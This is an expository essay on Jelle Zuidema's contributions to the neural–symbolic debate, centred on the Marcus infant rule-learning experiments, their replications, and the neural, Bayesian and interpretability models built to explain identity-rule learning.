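# Jelle Zuidema on the neural–symbolic debate and the cognitive plausibility of models

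## The infant experiment and the case for symbolic rules

Jelle Zuidema, who publishes as Willem Zuidema, is an associate professor at the University of Amsterdam. He works on language processing, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks) and computational models of cognition. Some of his work is part of the neural–symbolic debate in cognitive science, which is about whether rule-like thought requires explicit symbols and variables or can arise in networks without them.

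A symbolic model states rules over variables, such as "the first item equals the third". A neural network consists of simple connected units and learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections. Nothing inside it has to correspond to a rule or a variable. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks have difficulty explaining a property of thought they called systematicity. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain on the symbolic view, because a mind that has a structure with slots for the lover and the loved can fill them either way round. A network without slots might learn one sentence without becoming any more able to understand the other, so anyone who models the mind as a network has to explain why people who understand one also understand the other.

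In 2019, Alhama and Zuidema approached the debate through a much smaller example in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*. They reviewed a single experiment with infants, for which researchers had proposed competing models over twenty years. The rules in the experiment only involve repeating a syllable. Symbolic models handle such rules very easily, but neural network researchers had not agreed on what a network needs in order to learn them.

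### Three experiments with 7-month-olds

A team led by the psychologist Gary Marcus ran the experiment (Marcus et al., 1999). It used artificial grammar learning, in which researchers expose people or animals to sequences from an invented language and then test what they have learned. Each infant sat on a parent's lap in a three-sided booth while synthesised syllables played for about two minutes. Some infants heard sixteen triplets of the form ABA ("ga ti ga", "li na li"), three times each. Others heard ABB triplets ("ga ti ti", "li na na"). Both patterns are identity rules, which are defined by which positions hold the same item, whatever that item is.

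Twelve test trials followed, with syllables the infants had not heard in the familiarization phase. A light flashed on one side of the booth and a speaker behind it repeated a single triplet, such as "wo fe wo" or "wo fe fe", until the infant looked away for two seconds or fifteen seconds had passed. If infants had extracted the pattern, they should look longer when a triplet broke it. Sixteen infants took part in each of the three experiments, and nearly all did look longer.

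| Experiment | Patterns compared | Mean looking time, consistent triplets | Mean looking time, inconsistent triplets | Infants who looked longer at inconsistent triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| 2 | ABA and ABB, with phonetic controls | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| 3 | AAB and ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

The argument depends mainly on the test syllables being new. Earlier research had shown that infants track transitional probabilities, meaning how likely one syllable is to follow another. But "wo" and "fe" never occurred in familiarization, so the transitional probabilities in every test triplet are zero, and infants cannot use them to tell consistent triplets from inconsistent ones. They cannot use the number of syllables either, because every triplet has three.

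In experiment 1, some of the ABA training triplets followed a voiced–unvoiced–voiced consonant pattern, as in "ga ti ga", and so did the ABA test triplets. An infant could have learned that pattern without noticing that the first and third syllables were the same. For experiment 2, Marcus et al. therefore chose training syllables that all begin with a voiced consonant ("le di le", "wi je wi") and test syllables that differ in voicing ("ba po ba", "ko ga ko"), so that training contained no information about how voiced and unvoiced sounds combine. Infants might also have told ABB from ABA just by listening for a doubled syllable, which only ABB contains. Experiment 3 therefore compared AAB with ABB, which both contain a doubled syllable.

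The team admitted in a note that even then, an infant who attended only to the last two syllables could tell AAB from ABB. They argued that such an infant would have failed an earlier word-segmentation experiment, but that experiment used a different task and different infants.

Marcus et al. concluded that infants have at least two tools for learning language, one that tracks statistics and another that manipulates variables. The second can represent "the first item X is the same as the third item Y" and apply that to any X and Y, much as one can put any number into the equation y = x + 2. Alhama and Zuidema are more cautious. They write that, at a minimum, the infants picked up some regularity that separates the two patterns, and that more than one rule would fit the data.

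### Whether the finding holds up

That caution was that a significant difference in looking times between two sets of triplets can emerge even if infants have learned the intended rule only imperfectly, and that it does not show whether an infant could have predicted the next syllable. Other researchers have since asked whether the difference exists.

The first broad check supported the original finding but found a much smaller effect. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams (2018), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, pooled 63 experiments on 1,318 infants and found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 1.13, 0.76 and 1.19 in the three original experiments. The results varied far more than chance would explain, with stronger effects for speech and for other stimuli that mean something to an infant, such as pictures of dogs. To see whether journals'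 preference for positive results could have created the effect, Rabagliati and colleagues examined the distribution of the significant p-values. If there were no real effect, these should spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. They bunched near zero, which suggests that at least some of the studies detected a real effect.

None of those studies had repeated the original closely. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, did so with the recordings from experiment 2, the same head-turn procedure and the same age group, but with 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for 6.52 seconds at consistent triplets and 6.60 seconds at inconsistent ones. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was about 3 in favour of no effect, which is moderate evidence. Two of the laboratories had technical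 faults (one presented the test triplets in a fixed order, and one lost the last three trials for ten infants), though none of the four found a difference close to the original. Geambașu and colleagues also pointed to a footnote in a 2006 paper by LouAnn Gerken, who had piloted AAB against ABB with 7-month-olds, found no learning, and moved on to 9-month-olds.

Visser, Geambasu and colleagues published the largest test, *ManyBabies 3*, in September 2026. They analysed data from 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months from 30 laboratories in 16 countries, with a preregistered design and analysis plan. They found no effect of the rule overall, or in 30 of the 31 samples analysed separately; the exception had 15 usable infants. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring looking made no difference to the result. A group of 31 infants who by mistake heard four minutes of familiarization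 instead of two did no better.

Visser and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 30 for the null. They used a flat prior on the effects, which makes the size of a Bayes factor partly arbitrary, so the confidence interval is probably the better guide. It runs from −0.03 to 0.02 on the scale of log looking time, which is compatible with infants looking up to about 3% longer at inconsistent triplets, compared with 31% longer in the original experiment 2.

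The original result still has a narrow defence, because neither study played the original recordings to infants who were learning English. The Dutch infants heard synthetic English syllables, which may have been too strange for them to detect the pattern in two minutes. The 2026 study used new, naturally spoken syllables with the pitch and length evened out, so it did not exactly repeat the original. But this defence is especially awkward for the symbolic side because, as Visser and colleagues point out, a rule over variables should apply to any A and B that the infant can tell apart, regardless of fine details of the recording.

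So the experiment is now poor evidence that 7-month-olds learn abstract rules, but that doesn't mean networks can do what people do. Children end up with grammatical rules far more complicated than ABA, and some mechanism has to produce them. The rest of Marcus's case is about which mechanisms could, and it never depended on the learner's age.

### Why the network failed

Marcus et al. tested the simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990 and which researchers then used widely to model language learning. It reads a sequence one item at a time. Activity passes from the input units through a layer of hidden units to the output units. After each step, the network copies the hidden activity into context units, which feed back into the hidden layer at the next step. Its response to each syllable therefore depends on the syllables before it, which gives it a form of memory.

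Marcus's team trained such a network to predict the next syllable in the familiarization stream. It learned to do this well, but it could not distinguish consistent test triplets from inconsistent ones.

Marcus's explanation rests on an idea he calls the training space: the set of inputs whose every feature value occurred somewhere in training. Alhama and Zuidema give an example with three features, each of which can be 0 or 1. Suppose the training items are

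[1, 1, 1], [1, 0, 0] and [1, 0, 1].

The item [1, 1, 0] is new, but it lies inside the training space because each of its values appeared in the same position during training. The first feature was 1 in all three training items, the second was 1 in the first item, and the third was 0 in the second item. A network can therefore produce the new item by recombining values it produced in training. The item [0, 1, 0] lies outside the training space because the first feature was never 0 in training. A standard network will not predict it, even if the pattern looks simple to a person.

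The reason is the learning procedure. Backpropagation, the usual method, compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts each connection to reduce the error. It adjusts the connections into each output unit independently, so learning to produce one feature doesn't teach the network to produce another. If the correct value for a unit was always 1 during training, the connections into that unit end up producing 1.

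The simplest way to present syllables to a network is to use one unit per syllable. In a toy vocabulary of four, "ga" is [1, 0, 0, 0], "ti" is [0, 1, 0, 0], "li" is [0, 0, 1, 0] and "wo" is [0, 0, 0, 1]. If "wo" does not occur in training, the fourth unit is always 0. On the output side, every training step pushes that unit further towards 0. On the input side, the connections from the "wo" unit never change, because backpropagation changes a connection only when activity flows through it. When "wo" finally appears, it therefore activates connections that still have their random initial values. The same happens with any new syllable, since its unit has always been 0 during training. When the network learns from "ga ti ga" that "ga" returns in third place, what it learns is specific to "ga" and does not carry over to "wo".

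An obvious fix is to describe each syllable by its sounds, so that new syllables such as "wo" share features with old ones. Marcus et al. accepted that this could work for experiment 1, where a network could memorise the voiced–unvoiced–voiced sequence and recognise it at test. It should not work for experiments 2 and 3, which controlled for phonetic cues that infants could have used. All the training syllables there began with voiced consonants, but the test syllables "po" and "ko" did not, so the value "unvoiced" falls outside the training space, just as 0 did for the first feature in the example.

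Marcus inferred that a learner who generalises to wholly new items must have variables. It must be able to store the first syllable, whatever it is, and compare the third with it. People in the debate sometimes took this claim to be broader than it was. In a note to the paper, the team wrote that the problem lay with the kinds of network then popular, not with neural networks in general, and cited a less common architecture that does represent variables. Within months, other researchers were publishing networks meant to succeed without variables.

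### A symbolic learner that prefers the right rule

Marcus's proposal specifies the form of the rule but doesn't explain why a learner who hears "ga ti ga" should settle on ABA when "any three syllables" fits just as well. Frank and Tenenbaum (2011) supplied an answer in *Three ideal observer models for rule learning in simple languages*. Theirs is the strongest worked model on the symbolic side.

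Their learner starts with a set of candidate rules and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each rule *r* is, given the triplets *T* that it has heard:

$$p(r \mid T) = \frac{p(T \mid r)\,p(r)}{\sum_{r'} p(T \mid r')\,p(r')}$$

Here *p(r)* is the prior, the probability of the rule before any data. Frank and Tenenbaum make it uniform, so every rule starts out equally probable and only the likelihood can favor one over another. The likelihood, *p(T | r)*, is the probability of hearing these triplets if the rule is true. In the model, whoever produced the triplets drew them at random from all those the rule allows. If the rule allows |*r*| triplets, each one has probability 1/|*r*|, and the probability of the whole set is the product of these terms.

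Suppose the language has eight syllables, as in the familiarization phase of experiment 1. The ABA rule allows 8 × 8 = 64 triplets if A and B may be the same syllable, while "any three syllables" allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. An ABA triplet has probability 1/64 under the first rule and 1/512 under the second, so each one the learner hears favours ABA by a factor of 8. If these are the only two candidates and they start out equally likely, the probability of ABA is 8/9 after one triplet and 64/65 after two. After sixteen triplets, the odds in favour of ABA are about 280 trillion to one.

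This preference for the rule that allows the fewest sequences is the size principle. If the language allowed any three syllables, it would be a strange coincidence that the first always matched the third. The principle also fits Gerken's finding that 9-month-olds did not extract the general ABA pattern when all four training triplets had the same middle syllable ("le di le", "wi di wi", "ji di ji", "de di de"). With eight syllables, "A di A" allows only 8 triplets, so each of Gerken's triplets multiplies the odds in favour of it over ABA by 8.

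The model's result depends heavily on which candidate rules it is given. A "rule" that merely listed the sixteen training triplets would allow 16 sequences against ABA's 64, so by the arithmetic above it should win every time, but it is not among the candidates. Alhama and Zuidema note that the modellers defined the small set of hypotheses by hand for this experiment and included the identity relation in it. They still value the model because it is the only one in their review that makes explicit which bias leads a learner to favour one rule over another. In the neural networks, any such bias is implicit in the architecture and the training.

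Ansgar Endress disputed in 2013 that people have this bias. His participants heard ABB triplets of spoken syllables, then chose between ABB triplets of monkey calls and AAB triplets of human speech. Endress reasoned that they should have picked the monkey calls if they had learned the narrower rule. They preferred the human speech, as if they had learned something like "any sequence of human syllables". Frank (2013) replied that this preference was for a kind of sound, not a rule. Frank also distinguished the claim that a mental process is optimal, the best possible solution to a problem, from the weaker claim that it is rational, a well-designed solution given limits such as memory. Frank wrote that Endress was echoing familiar criticisms of the optimality claim.

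Alhama and Zuidema regard the matter as unsettled, and the experiment seems poorly suited to settling it. The smallest rule that fits what the participants heard is "ABB, in human speech". Both test options break this rule, because the monkey triplets use the wrong sounds and the human triplets have the wrong order. The size principle alone does not determine which violation should bother people more.

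Even if the evidence favoured the size principle, that would not show that anyone has variables in their head. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a cognitive ability. A computational explanation sets out what problem the mind solves and why, an algorithmic one gives the procedure and the representations it works on, and an implementational one describes the physical machinery. Frank and Tenenbaum offer their model as an "ideal learner" at the computational level. It calculates which rule the evidence supports, given the candidate rules and the assumption about sampling. The letters A and B are the modellers' notation for the candidate rules, and an infant or a neural network could arrive at the same preference by a quite different procedure.

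Marcus's own proposal is slightly more specific, since storing syllables in variables is a claim about representation. But it includes no procedure for deriving a rule from a stream of syllables. Alhama and Zuidema found no cognitively realistic symbolic model that did this for the infant experiment. The simple recurrent network failed on the test triplets, but it did include a learning procedure.

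## The case that neural networks can learn the rules

Marcus's team had tested one kind of network, which began the task with no experience. Within a few years, researchers had tried to answer them by changing the network, the task, the encoding of the syllables and the network's prior experience. Alhama and Zuidema review ten networks from 1999 to 2002, and the modellers reported success with every one. Marcus replied to many of the modellers, usually arguing either that the network contained variables after all or that the simulation did not match what the infants had done.

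### The first replies

The infants had been listening to speech for seven months before the experiment, so Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman gave a simple recurrent network some prior experience too. They presented 120 different syllables and trained one output unit to signal whether each syllable was the same as the previous one. They then trained another output unit to tell ABA from ABB. On the test triplets from experiment 2, that unit gave 0.004 for "ba po ba" and 0.008 for "ko ga ko", compared with 0.853 for "ba po po" and 0.622 for "ko ga ga".

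So the network could tell the patterns apart, but it had more help than the infants. It trained on both patterns, which gave it negative examples, and it received corrections throughout.

Marcus also pointed out that the corrections for the sameness unit followed a symbolic rule, "if X equals Y then 1, else 0", and took this as a sign that the task needs symbols. Alhama and Zuidema reply that the corrections come from outside the network and do not change which solutions it can reach, so being able to write them as a rule does not mean that the network performs symbolic operations. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, add that the same argument would apply to crows and baboons trained on matching tasks. Marcus's objection seems weak on this point, though it is still unclear where an infant would get a signal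 for sameness.

Gerry Altmann and Zoltan Dienes treated the test as a transfer problem. Their network had separate groups of input and output units for the familiarization syllables and the test syllables, plus an extra layer between the input and the hidden units. After ordinary training, they froze the connections from the extra layer to the hidden layer, which presumably held the pattern. They then presented each test triplet several times while the other connections kept learning. The network's final predictions were closer to the correct syllable for consistent triplets than for inconsistent ones.

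Marcus replied that this depends on how one scores the output. If the syllable whose unit is most active counts as the network's answer, the network switches between the two patterns. Alhama and Zuidema agree that the model is not the final answer, because it does not specify which connections to freeze or when, and an infant has no obvious reason to treat "wo" and "ga" as belonging to different domains. They also noticed that the modellers encoded the silence between triplets as two different pauses, which gave the network information about position that the infants could not hear. They still think the model was useful, because it suggests that a network may need to keep some connections fixed to generalise.

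Thomas Shultz's network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input as its output. It took in a whole triplet at once, rather than as a sequence, through three units, one for each position. Each syllable was represented by an arbitrary number. The network reproduced consistent triplets more accurately than inconsistent ones. Marcus objected that with one unit per syllable, the network could copy a value from input to output, as a variable would. Vilcu and Hadley analysed the network in 2005 and found that it did not do this. But they found that it could not tell the patterns apart when the triplets used different phonemes, and that it failed on numbers outside its training range. If they were right, the network had learned something much narrower than ABA. Shultz and Alan Bale contested their criticism in 2006.

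Some modellers built a way to detect repetition into their networks. Shastri and Chang used one group of units for the phonetic features of a syllable and another for the three positions in a triplet. A syllable occupies a position when the two groups fire in synchrony. During training, the target for each syllable included every position where it occurs, so each "le" in "le di le" came with the first and third positions switched on. The training signal therefore already contained the repetition. Marcus accepted the model as one that implements variables in time instead of space, and Shastri and Chang had not offered it as a refutation.

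Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus first tried a recurrent network without a repetition detector, which did not reproduce the infants' behaviour. They then added a short-term memory for the last five syllables and a component that checks whether any of them matches the current one. This version responded faster to consistent triplets. Since the added parts made the difference, the result fits Marcus's view that the learner needs special equipment. Alhama and Zuidema locate the variables in the component that the modellers built by hand to read each memory position. A network with the memory but no such component might learn to use the memory, but it would be a different kind of model.

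The other five networks, by Negishi, Christiansen and Curtin, Sirois and colleagues, Gasser and Colunga, and Altmann alone, ran into similar trouble.

| Network | What the modellers changed | Reported result | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi (1999) | Encoded syllables as real numbers for vowel height and place of articulation | Larger errors on inconsistent triplets | Marcus: such a unit acts as a variable. Alhama and Zuidema are not convinced, because the hidden layer distorts the value |
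| Christiansen and Curtin (1999) | Trained the network to find syllable boundaries | Better segmentation of inconsistent triplets | The recording already had pauses between syllables |
| Sirois et al. (2000) | Connected all units to each other, with a fading memory within each triplet | Inconsistent triplets took more presentations to learn | The design only fits sequences of one length |
| Gasser and Colunga (2000) | Built in units for sameness and difference | Stronger activity for consistent triplets | It assumes that infants have a repetition detector |
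| Altmann (2002) | Pre-trained on 10,000 artificial sentences, with no frozen connections | Better predictions for consistent triplets | The network goes on learning during repeated test presentations |

Unlike Marcus's network, these networks responded differently to the two patterns when the syllables were new. But most of the modellers tested only whether their networks responded differently to consistent and inconsistent triplets, and a network can do that without having learned the rule.

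### Pre-wiring and pre-training

Alhama and Zuidema (2018), in *Pre-Wiring and Pre-Training*, set a stricter test for a network of their own. They argue that the debate had confused whether a network can represent a general rule with whether its learning procedure can find one. The second question depends on the state the network starts from, and infants do not start from nothing. The first version of the paper was a 2016 workshop paper with the same title, and Garrido Alhama's (2017) doctoral dissertation, *Computational Modelling of Artificial Language Learning*, which Zuidema co-supervised, also has a chapter on the work.

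The model is an echo state network. Like a simple recurrent network, it feeds its previous hidden activity back in, but its input and recurrent connections stay fixed and only the output connections learn:

$$x(t) = f\big(W^{in}u(t) + W^{res}x(t-1)\big), \qquad y(t) = f^{out}\big(W^{out}x(t)\big)$$

Here *u(t)* is the syllable at step *t*, *x(t)* is the activity of the hidden units, and *y(t)* is the network's prediction of the next syllable. The *W* terms are the connection strengths, and *f* and *f^out* convert each unit's total input into its activity. Each syllable continues to affect *x* over the following steps, but the effect fades. It also changes form from step to step, which makes the first syllable hard to recover through the output connections.

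The pre-wiring deals with this problem. Alhama and Zuidema arranged the hidden units in layers and linked each unit to its counterpart in the next layer by a connection of strength 1. A syllable then passes from layer to layer, weakening a little but keeping the same form. Engineers call this a delay line, and neuroscientists have found delay lines in the part of the barn owl's brain that locates sounds.

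They compared the networks on 25 test triplets instead of the original handful, using hundreds of combinations of settings and sixteen simulated infants per combination. The table gives the percentage of combinations in which the network did significantly better on consistent triplets and, in brackets, the percentage in which it did better on inconsistent ones.

| Network | Trained on ABA | Trained on ABB |
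|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 1.9 (1.3) | 39.4 (0) |
| Echo state network | 1.5 (21.5) | 60.5 (0) |
| Echo state network with delay line | 11.3 (5.7) | 57.5 (0.2) |

ABB is easier for all three, probably because the syllable to repeat has had less time to fade. The delay line helps with ABA, but even with it, most settings show no significant difference. Alhama and Zuidema found that even with the best settings, the network rarely predicted the exact syllable more than 12% of the time for ABA or 20% for ABB.

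The pre-training repeatedly exposes the network to new syllables. In the first round, it trains on triplets made from four A syllables and four B syllables. Before the next round, one syllable of each type is replaced with a new one, while the network's connections keep their strengths. The test syllables stay the same throughout. A solution tied to particular syllables keeps failing on the new ones, so learning should gradually move towards one that works for any syllable.

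Over 100 rounds, accuracy on the test triplets rose from very low to high for both patterns. Without the delay line, the same training left accuracy close to 0 for ABA and mostly around 20% for ABB. Alhama and Zuidema conclude that a network needs both a memory that preserves earlier items and experience that introduces novelty gradually.

This is the best of the early answers to Marcus, because the network predicts the right syllable without any instruction to look for repetitions. But before it was tested on completing ABA triplets, the network was pre-trained on the same ABA pattern with a long series of syllables. Infants get no such training in their first seven months. Alhama and Zuidema left for future work the question of whether pre-training on an unrelated grammar would be enough. The syllables were also bundles of phonetic features, and after 100 rounds the network had probably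 been trained on every feature value in the test, which would put the test syllables inside Marcus's training space. The result would still not be trivial, since the network without a delay line had the same training and failed.

Marcus could also say that the layers of a delay line are variables, because each holds the syllable from a fixed number of steps earlier. Alhama and Zuidema answer that the layers are not isolated from the rest of the network, and that the network has to learn how to use them. They add that if people still want to call this rules over variables, the model unites the two sides. That seems fair, and it shows that much of the disagreement is about what counts as a variable.

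Zuidema had already worked on the broader problem of systematicity. In *Systematicity and the need for encapsulated representations* (2014), a chapter in a book on Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, Borensztajn, Zuidema and Bechtel propose that systematic thought needs encapsulated representations. In programming, encapsulation means packaging content so that the rest of the program can use it without access to what is inside. A network with representations of this kind could handle "John" and "Mary" in the same way whatever each contains, which is much of what a symbol does. The proposal is therefore closer to combining neural and symbolic approaches than to defending networks without structure.

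### Why the encoding matters

Mathematical work has since supported part of Marcus's argument. Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, showed that certain learning algorithms cannot extend an identity rule to new items unless they train on virtually all possible inputs. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for deep networks that learn by backpropagation and have a separate input unit for each item. Encodings in which items share units allow only partial generalisation.

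Shared units may not be enough either. *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018) reports that standard networks still failed when every input unit had been active at some point in training. Their structure does not favour comparing the same feature across syllables over any other comparison.

Geiger and colleagues accepted the mathematical point and changed the encoding. They represented each item as a random list of numbers, so that every input unit was active for every item and all the connections were trained. They also had the network predict a list of numbers instead of choosing from a fixed vocabulary, and took the nearest item as its answer. They trained a recurrent network on all 380 ABA sequences possible with 20 items, with no negative examples. Given an item it had never seen, the network then had to produce a different item and repeat the first.

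The network learned to do this, but it needed tens of thousands of training examples, counting repeats, whereas the infants heard 48 triplets. A simpler network that judged whether two items were the same needed more than 1,000 examples to become nearly perfect. Geiger and colleagues attribute the negative conclusions of earlier work, including Alhama and Zuidema's, to its feature-based encodings. Their result supports the view that a network can learn the rule without built-in symbols, but it does not explain how anyone could learn it in two minutes.

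Networks can also generalise by reusing connections. In one of Marcus's tasks, a network learns to copy even binary numbers, which all end in 0, and then has to copy odd ones. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) uses a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of connection strengths at every position, so what it learns about a 1 elsewhere in the number also applies to the last digit. This counts against the claim that networks need overlapping features to generalise, though the designer has to build in the assumption that all positions work alike.

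### Symbols inside language models

Researchers can now look for variables inside a trained network instead of arguing about whether its design contains them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Llama3-70B, a language model whose internal workings can be inspected. They gave it two complete ABA or ABB triplets of arbitrary words or word fragments, followed by the first two items of a third triplet. The model completed the third triplet correctly 95% of the time.

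The model does this with attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Yang and colleagues identified three stages:

1. Early heads connect the last item of each example to the earlier item that it matches, and record its role (A or B).
2. Heads in the middle of the network use the roles in the examples to predict which role comes next.
3. Later heads look up the item that has this role in the unfinished triplet.

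To test the first stage, they used pairs of prompts in which the same item ended an example but had role A in one prompt and role B in the other. When they copied the activity of the early heads from one prompt to the other, the model's answer shifted towards the one required by the other rule. Disabling the most important heads of any of the three types quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Disabling unimportant heads had this effect only when almost all of them were disabled.

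Yang and colleagues present this as a possible resolution of the debate. The model developed something like variables, which supports the older claim that abstract thought needs symbols of some kind. But it did so without having them built in, which goes against Marcus. The variables are imperfect because the heads also keep some information about the particular items.

The model's training data presumably included all of these items, so the experiment does not test Marcus's claim about items outside the training space. But the infants had probably heard sounds like "wo" and "fe" at home, so their experiment may not test it either.

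Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked whether these mechanisms come from the design of language models or from their training data. They trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules, then altered the internal record of an item's role and measured how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. The network almost never switched after training on 200 examples, and always switched after training on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 items, it switched 5% of the time when it had to learn two rules and 95% of the time when it had to learn ten.

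The network's design mattered much less. Even a plain network with no attention heads switched every time after varied training, although it took about twice as long as a standard language model to learn the task. How it represents the roles is still unknown. The standard models developed attention heads like those in Yang's first stage but not like those in the other two stages, so they only partly reproduce what happens in Llama.

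This fits Alhama and Zuidema's case for pre-training, since in both studies varied experience pushed the network towards a general solution. The plain network needed no memory because it received the whole sequence at once, with each item in its own place. The delay line gave Alhama and Zuidema's network much the same advantage, so the result is weaker evidence against pre-wiring than it first appears.

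In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) use Marr's levels to combine the neural and symbolic positions in a different way. They argue that networks can now combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn new tasks from a few examples, so these abilities are no longer good evidence that people's mental processes are symbolic. This gives the neural side the stronger case at Marr's algorithmic level. Symbols would still describe the problem that a mind has to solve, which is Marr's computational level, and the networks learned from data produced by symbolic systems such as language and computer code.

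Yang's findings complicate this division, because when a network computes roles and then uses them to look up items, those roles are part of its procedure. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks may implement symbolic systems, and they want more research on the mechanisms before anyone decides. They also say that large language models learn from trillions of words, compared with perhaps 10 to 100 million for a person, and that the models' abilities are less impressive when they train on as few words as a person does.

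## How models should be judged and used alongside experiments

The modellers who built the ten networks all reported success, but they measured it differently, which is Alhama and Zuidema's main complaint about the field. Several measured how far the network's output was from the correct one. Others measured how active an output unit became, how quickly the right unit responded, or how many presentations the network needed to learn a triplet. Marcus's team wrote only that their network could not distinguish the two kinds of triplet, and did not explain how they had checked. These results have no common scale, so nobody can say which network did best.

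### Telling patterns apart and learning the rule

Many rules could make a learner respond differently to the two patterns, so a common scale would not have been enough. Alhama and Zuidema list several rules that an infant in Marcus's experiments might have learned, and the table shows which experiments each would explain.

| What the learner notices | Experiment 1 (ABA, ABB) | Experiment 2 (ABA, ABB, phonetic controls) | Experiment 3 (AAB, ABB) |
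|---|---|---|---|
| There are three syllables | No | No | No |
| Some syllable occurs twice | No | No | No |
| Whether the first two syllables match | No | No | Yes |
| Whether the last two syllables match | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the first and last syllables match | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether a repeated syllable follows itself directly | Yes | Yes | No |
| The order of voiced and unvoiced consonants | Yes | No | No |

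An infant who noticed only whether the last two syllables match would have passed all three experiments by Marcus's team. After hearing ABA triplets, that infant would accept "wo fe ko" because its last two syllables differ, even though it is not ABA. The experiments included no test triplets like this.

Networks can also pass an easy test without learning the rule it is meant to test. In one experiment, Li and Webb trained networks on a vocabulary of 100 items, each of which appeared only as A or only as B. The networks scored near the maximum on new sequences that kept these roles. When Li and Webb swapped the roles, the networks failed because they had learned each item's role instead of the rule.

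Alhama and Zuidema therefore propose a two-part test. A model's responses to consistent and inconsistent items should differ significantly, and the model should also generalise accurately to new items, for example by predicting the last syllable of a new triplet. Before pre-training, their own network with a delay line often passed the first part for ABB, but not the second.

Nobody knows whether infants would pass the second part, and Alhama and Zuidema write that they know of no procedure for finding out. A network that always predicts the right syllable could be a better learner than any infant, which would make it a poor model of infants. The first part now has a problem too, because the large 2026 replication found no difference in looking times. A network that clearly separates the patterns after 48 triplets may therefore fit infants worse than one that doesn't.

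Experimenters also use different measures, and Levelt (2019), in *On Empirical Methodology, Constraints, and Hierarchy in Artificial Grammar Learning*, points out that there is no reason to expect looking times, grammaticality judgments and brain recordings to measure the same thing. Training differs too, since animals often receive a reward or a penalty after each response, while people usually just listen. When adults in one study received feedback on ABA-like rules, they learned faster and extended the rule to new structures. A difference between species, or between a model and a person, may therefore come from the training.

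### Combining neural and Bayesian models

Alhama and Zuidema conclude that neural networks and Bayesian models are "somewhat complementary". A neural network offers an account of how a learner finds regularities in the input at all, but it is hard to predict which regularity the network will settle on. A Bayesian model gives an explicit reason for preferring one rule over another, but only after the modeller has supplied the candidate rules.

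This is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves open how one system could do both jobs. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to build such a system. They drew thousands of small artificial languages from a Bayesian model that favours simple definitions. For each language, they trained a copy of a network on some strings, tested it on others, and adjusted the original network's starting connections so that the next copy would learn better. After 25,000 rounds, the network could learn new artificial languages from a few examples and aspects of English syntax from ordinary text.

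*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that McCoy and Griffiths's network acquired the Bayesian preference for simpler hypotheses. A prior counts against complicated hypotheses throughout learning, whereas further training can erase a good starting point. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training on each new language after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, its errors on new strings rose as its errors on the training strings fell.

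They also found that the network could get a perfect score without learning a language's rule. McCoy and Griffiths had scored it on the 25 most frequent strings of each language, many of which it had usually seen in training. In one language, every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on 1,000 strings, none with more than 16 a's, the network had a perfect score but could predict where a string should end only for up to 38 a's. Training on 100,000 strings raised this only to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, so it would be right for any number of a's.

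So the network did not learn the Bayesian learner's rule, although it handled strings much longer than any in its training data. This failure does not clearly make it a worse model of people, because someone who heard 39 a's in a row would probably also lose track unless they were deliberately counting.

### What the review asks of future models

The review ends with nine desiderata. One is for agreed evaluation criteria, and three others are about input and perception. Alhama and Zuidema want modellers to find out which features of a syllable matter and how much overlap between old and new syllables a network needs. They had heard of unpublished null results with other syllables, and thought these suggested that low-level sound cues might be important. They also want models to include perceptual biases, since people learn repetitions more easily at the edges of a sequence than in the middle.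 Finally, they want models to take in continuous speech. In one experiment, people learned dependencies between non-adjacent items better when the speech was faster, and a network that receives one syllable per step cannot represent speed.

Modellers should also give networks relevant prior experience, in a way that shows which part of that experience helps. Pre-training on everything at once might produce the right behaviour without explaining it.

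Alhama and Zuidema make two requests about competition between rules. First, they ask how several rules can coexist in one learner and what determines which one it applies. In their example, adapted from Tenenbaum and Griffiths, a student sees the numbers 30 and 40 and has to say whether 41 or 50 belongs with them. A mathematics student would probably choose 50, as another multiple of ten, but a medical student thinking about dangerous cholesterol levels might choose 41. Second, they want networks to have some independently motivated pressure towards general solutions, because a network can fit its training data in many ways that do not carry over to new items.

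Learning from brief exposure is still the hardest request for models to meet. Networks usually go through the same few triplets many times. If this repetition is defended as rehearsal in short-term memory, the model cannot distinguish what people learn at once from what takes them months. McCoy and Griffiths's network needs few examples to learn a new language, but only after 25,000 rounds of preparation.

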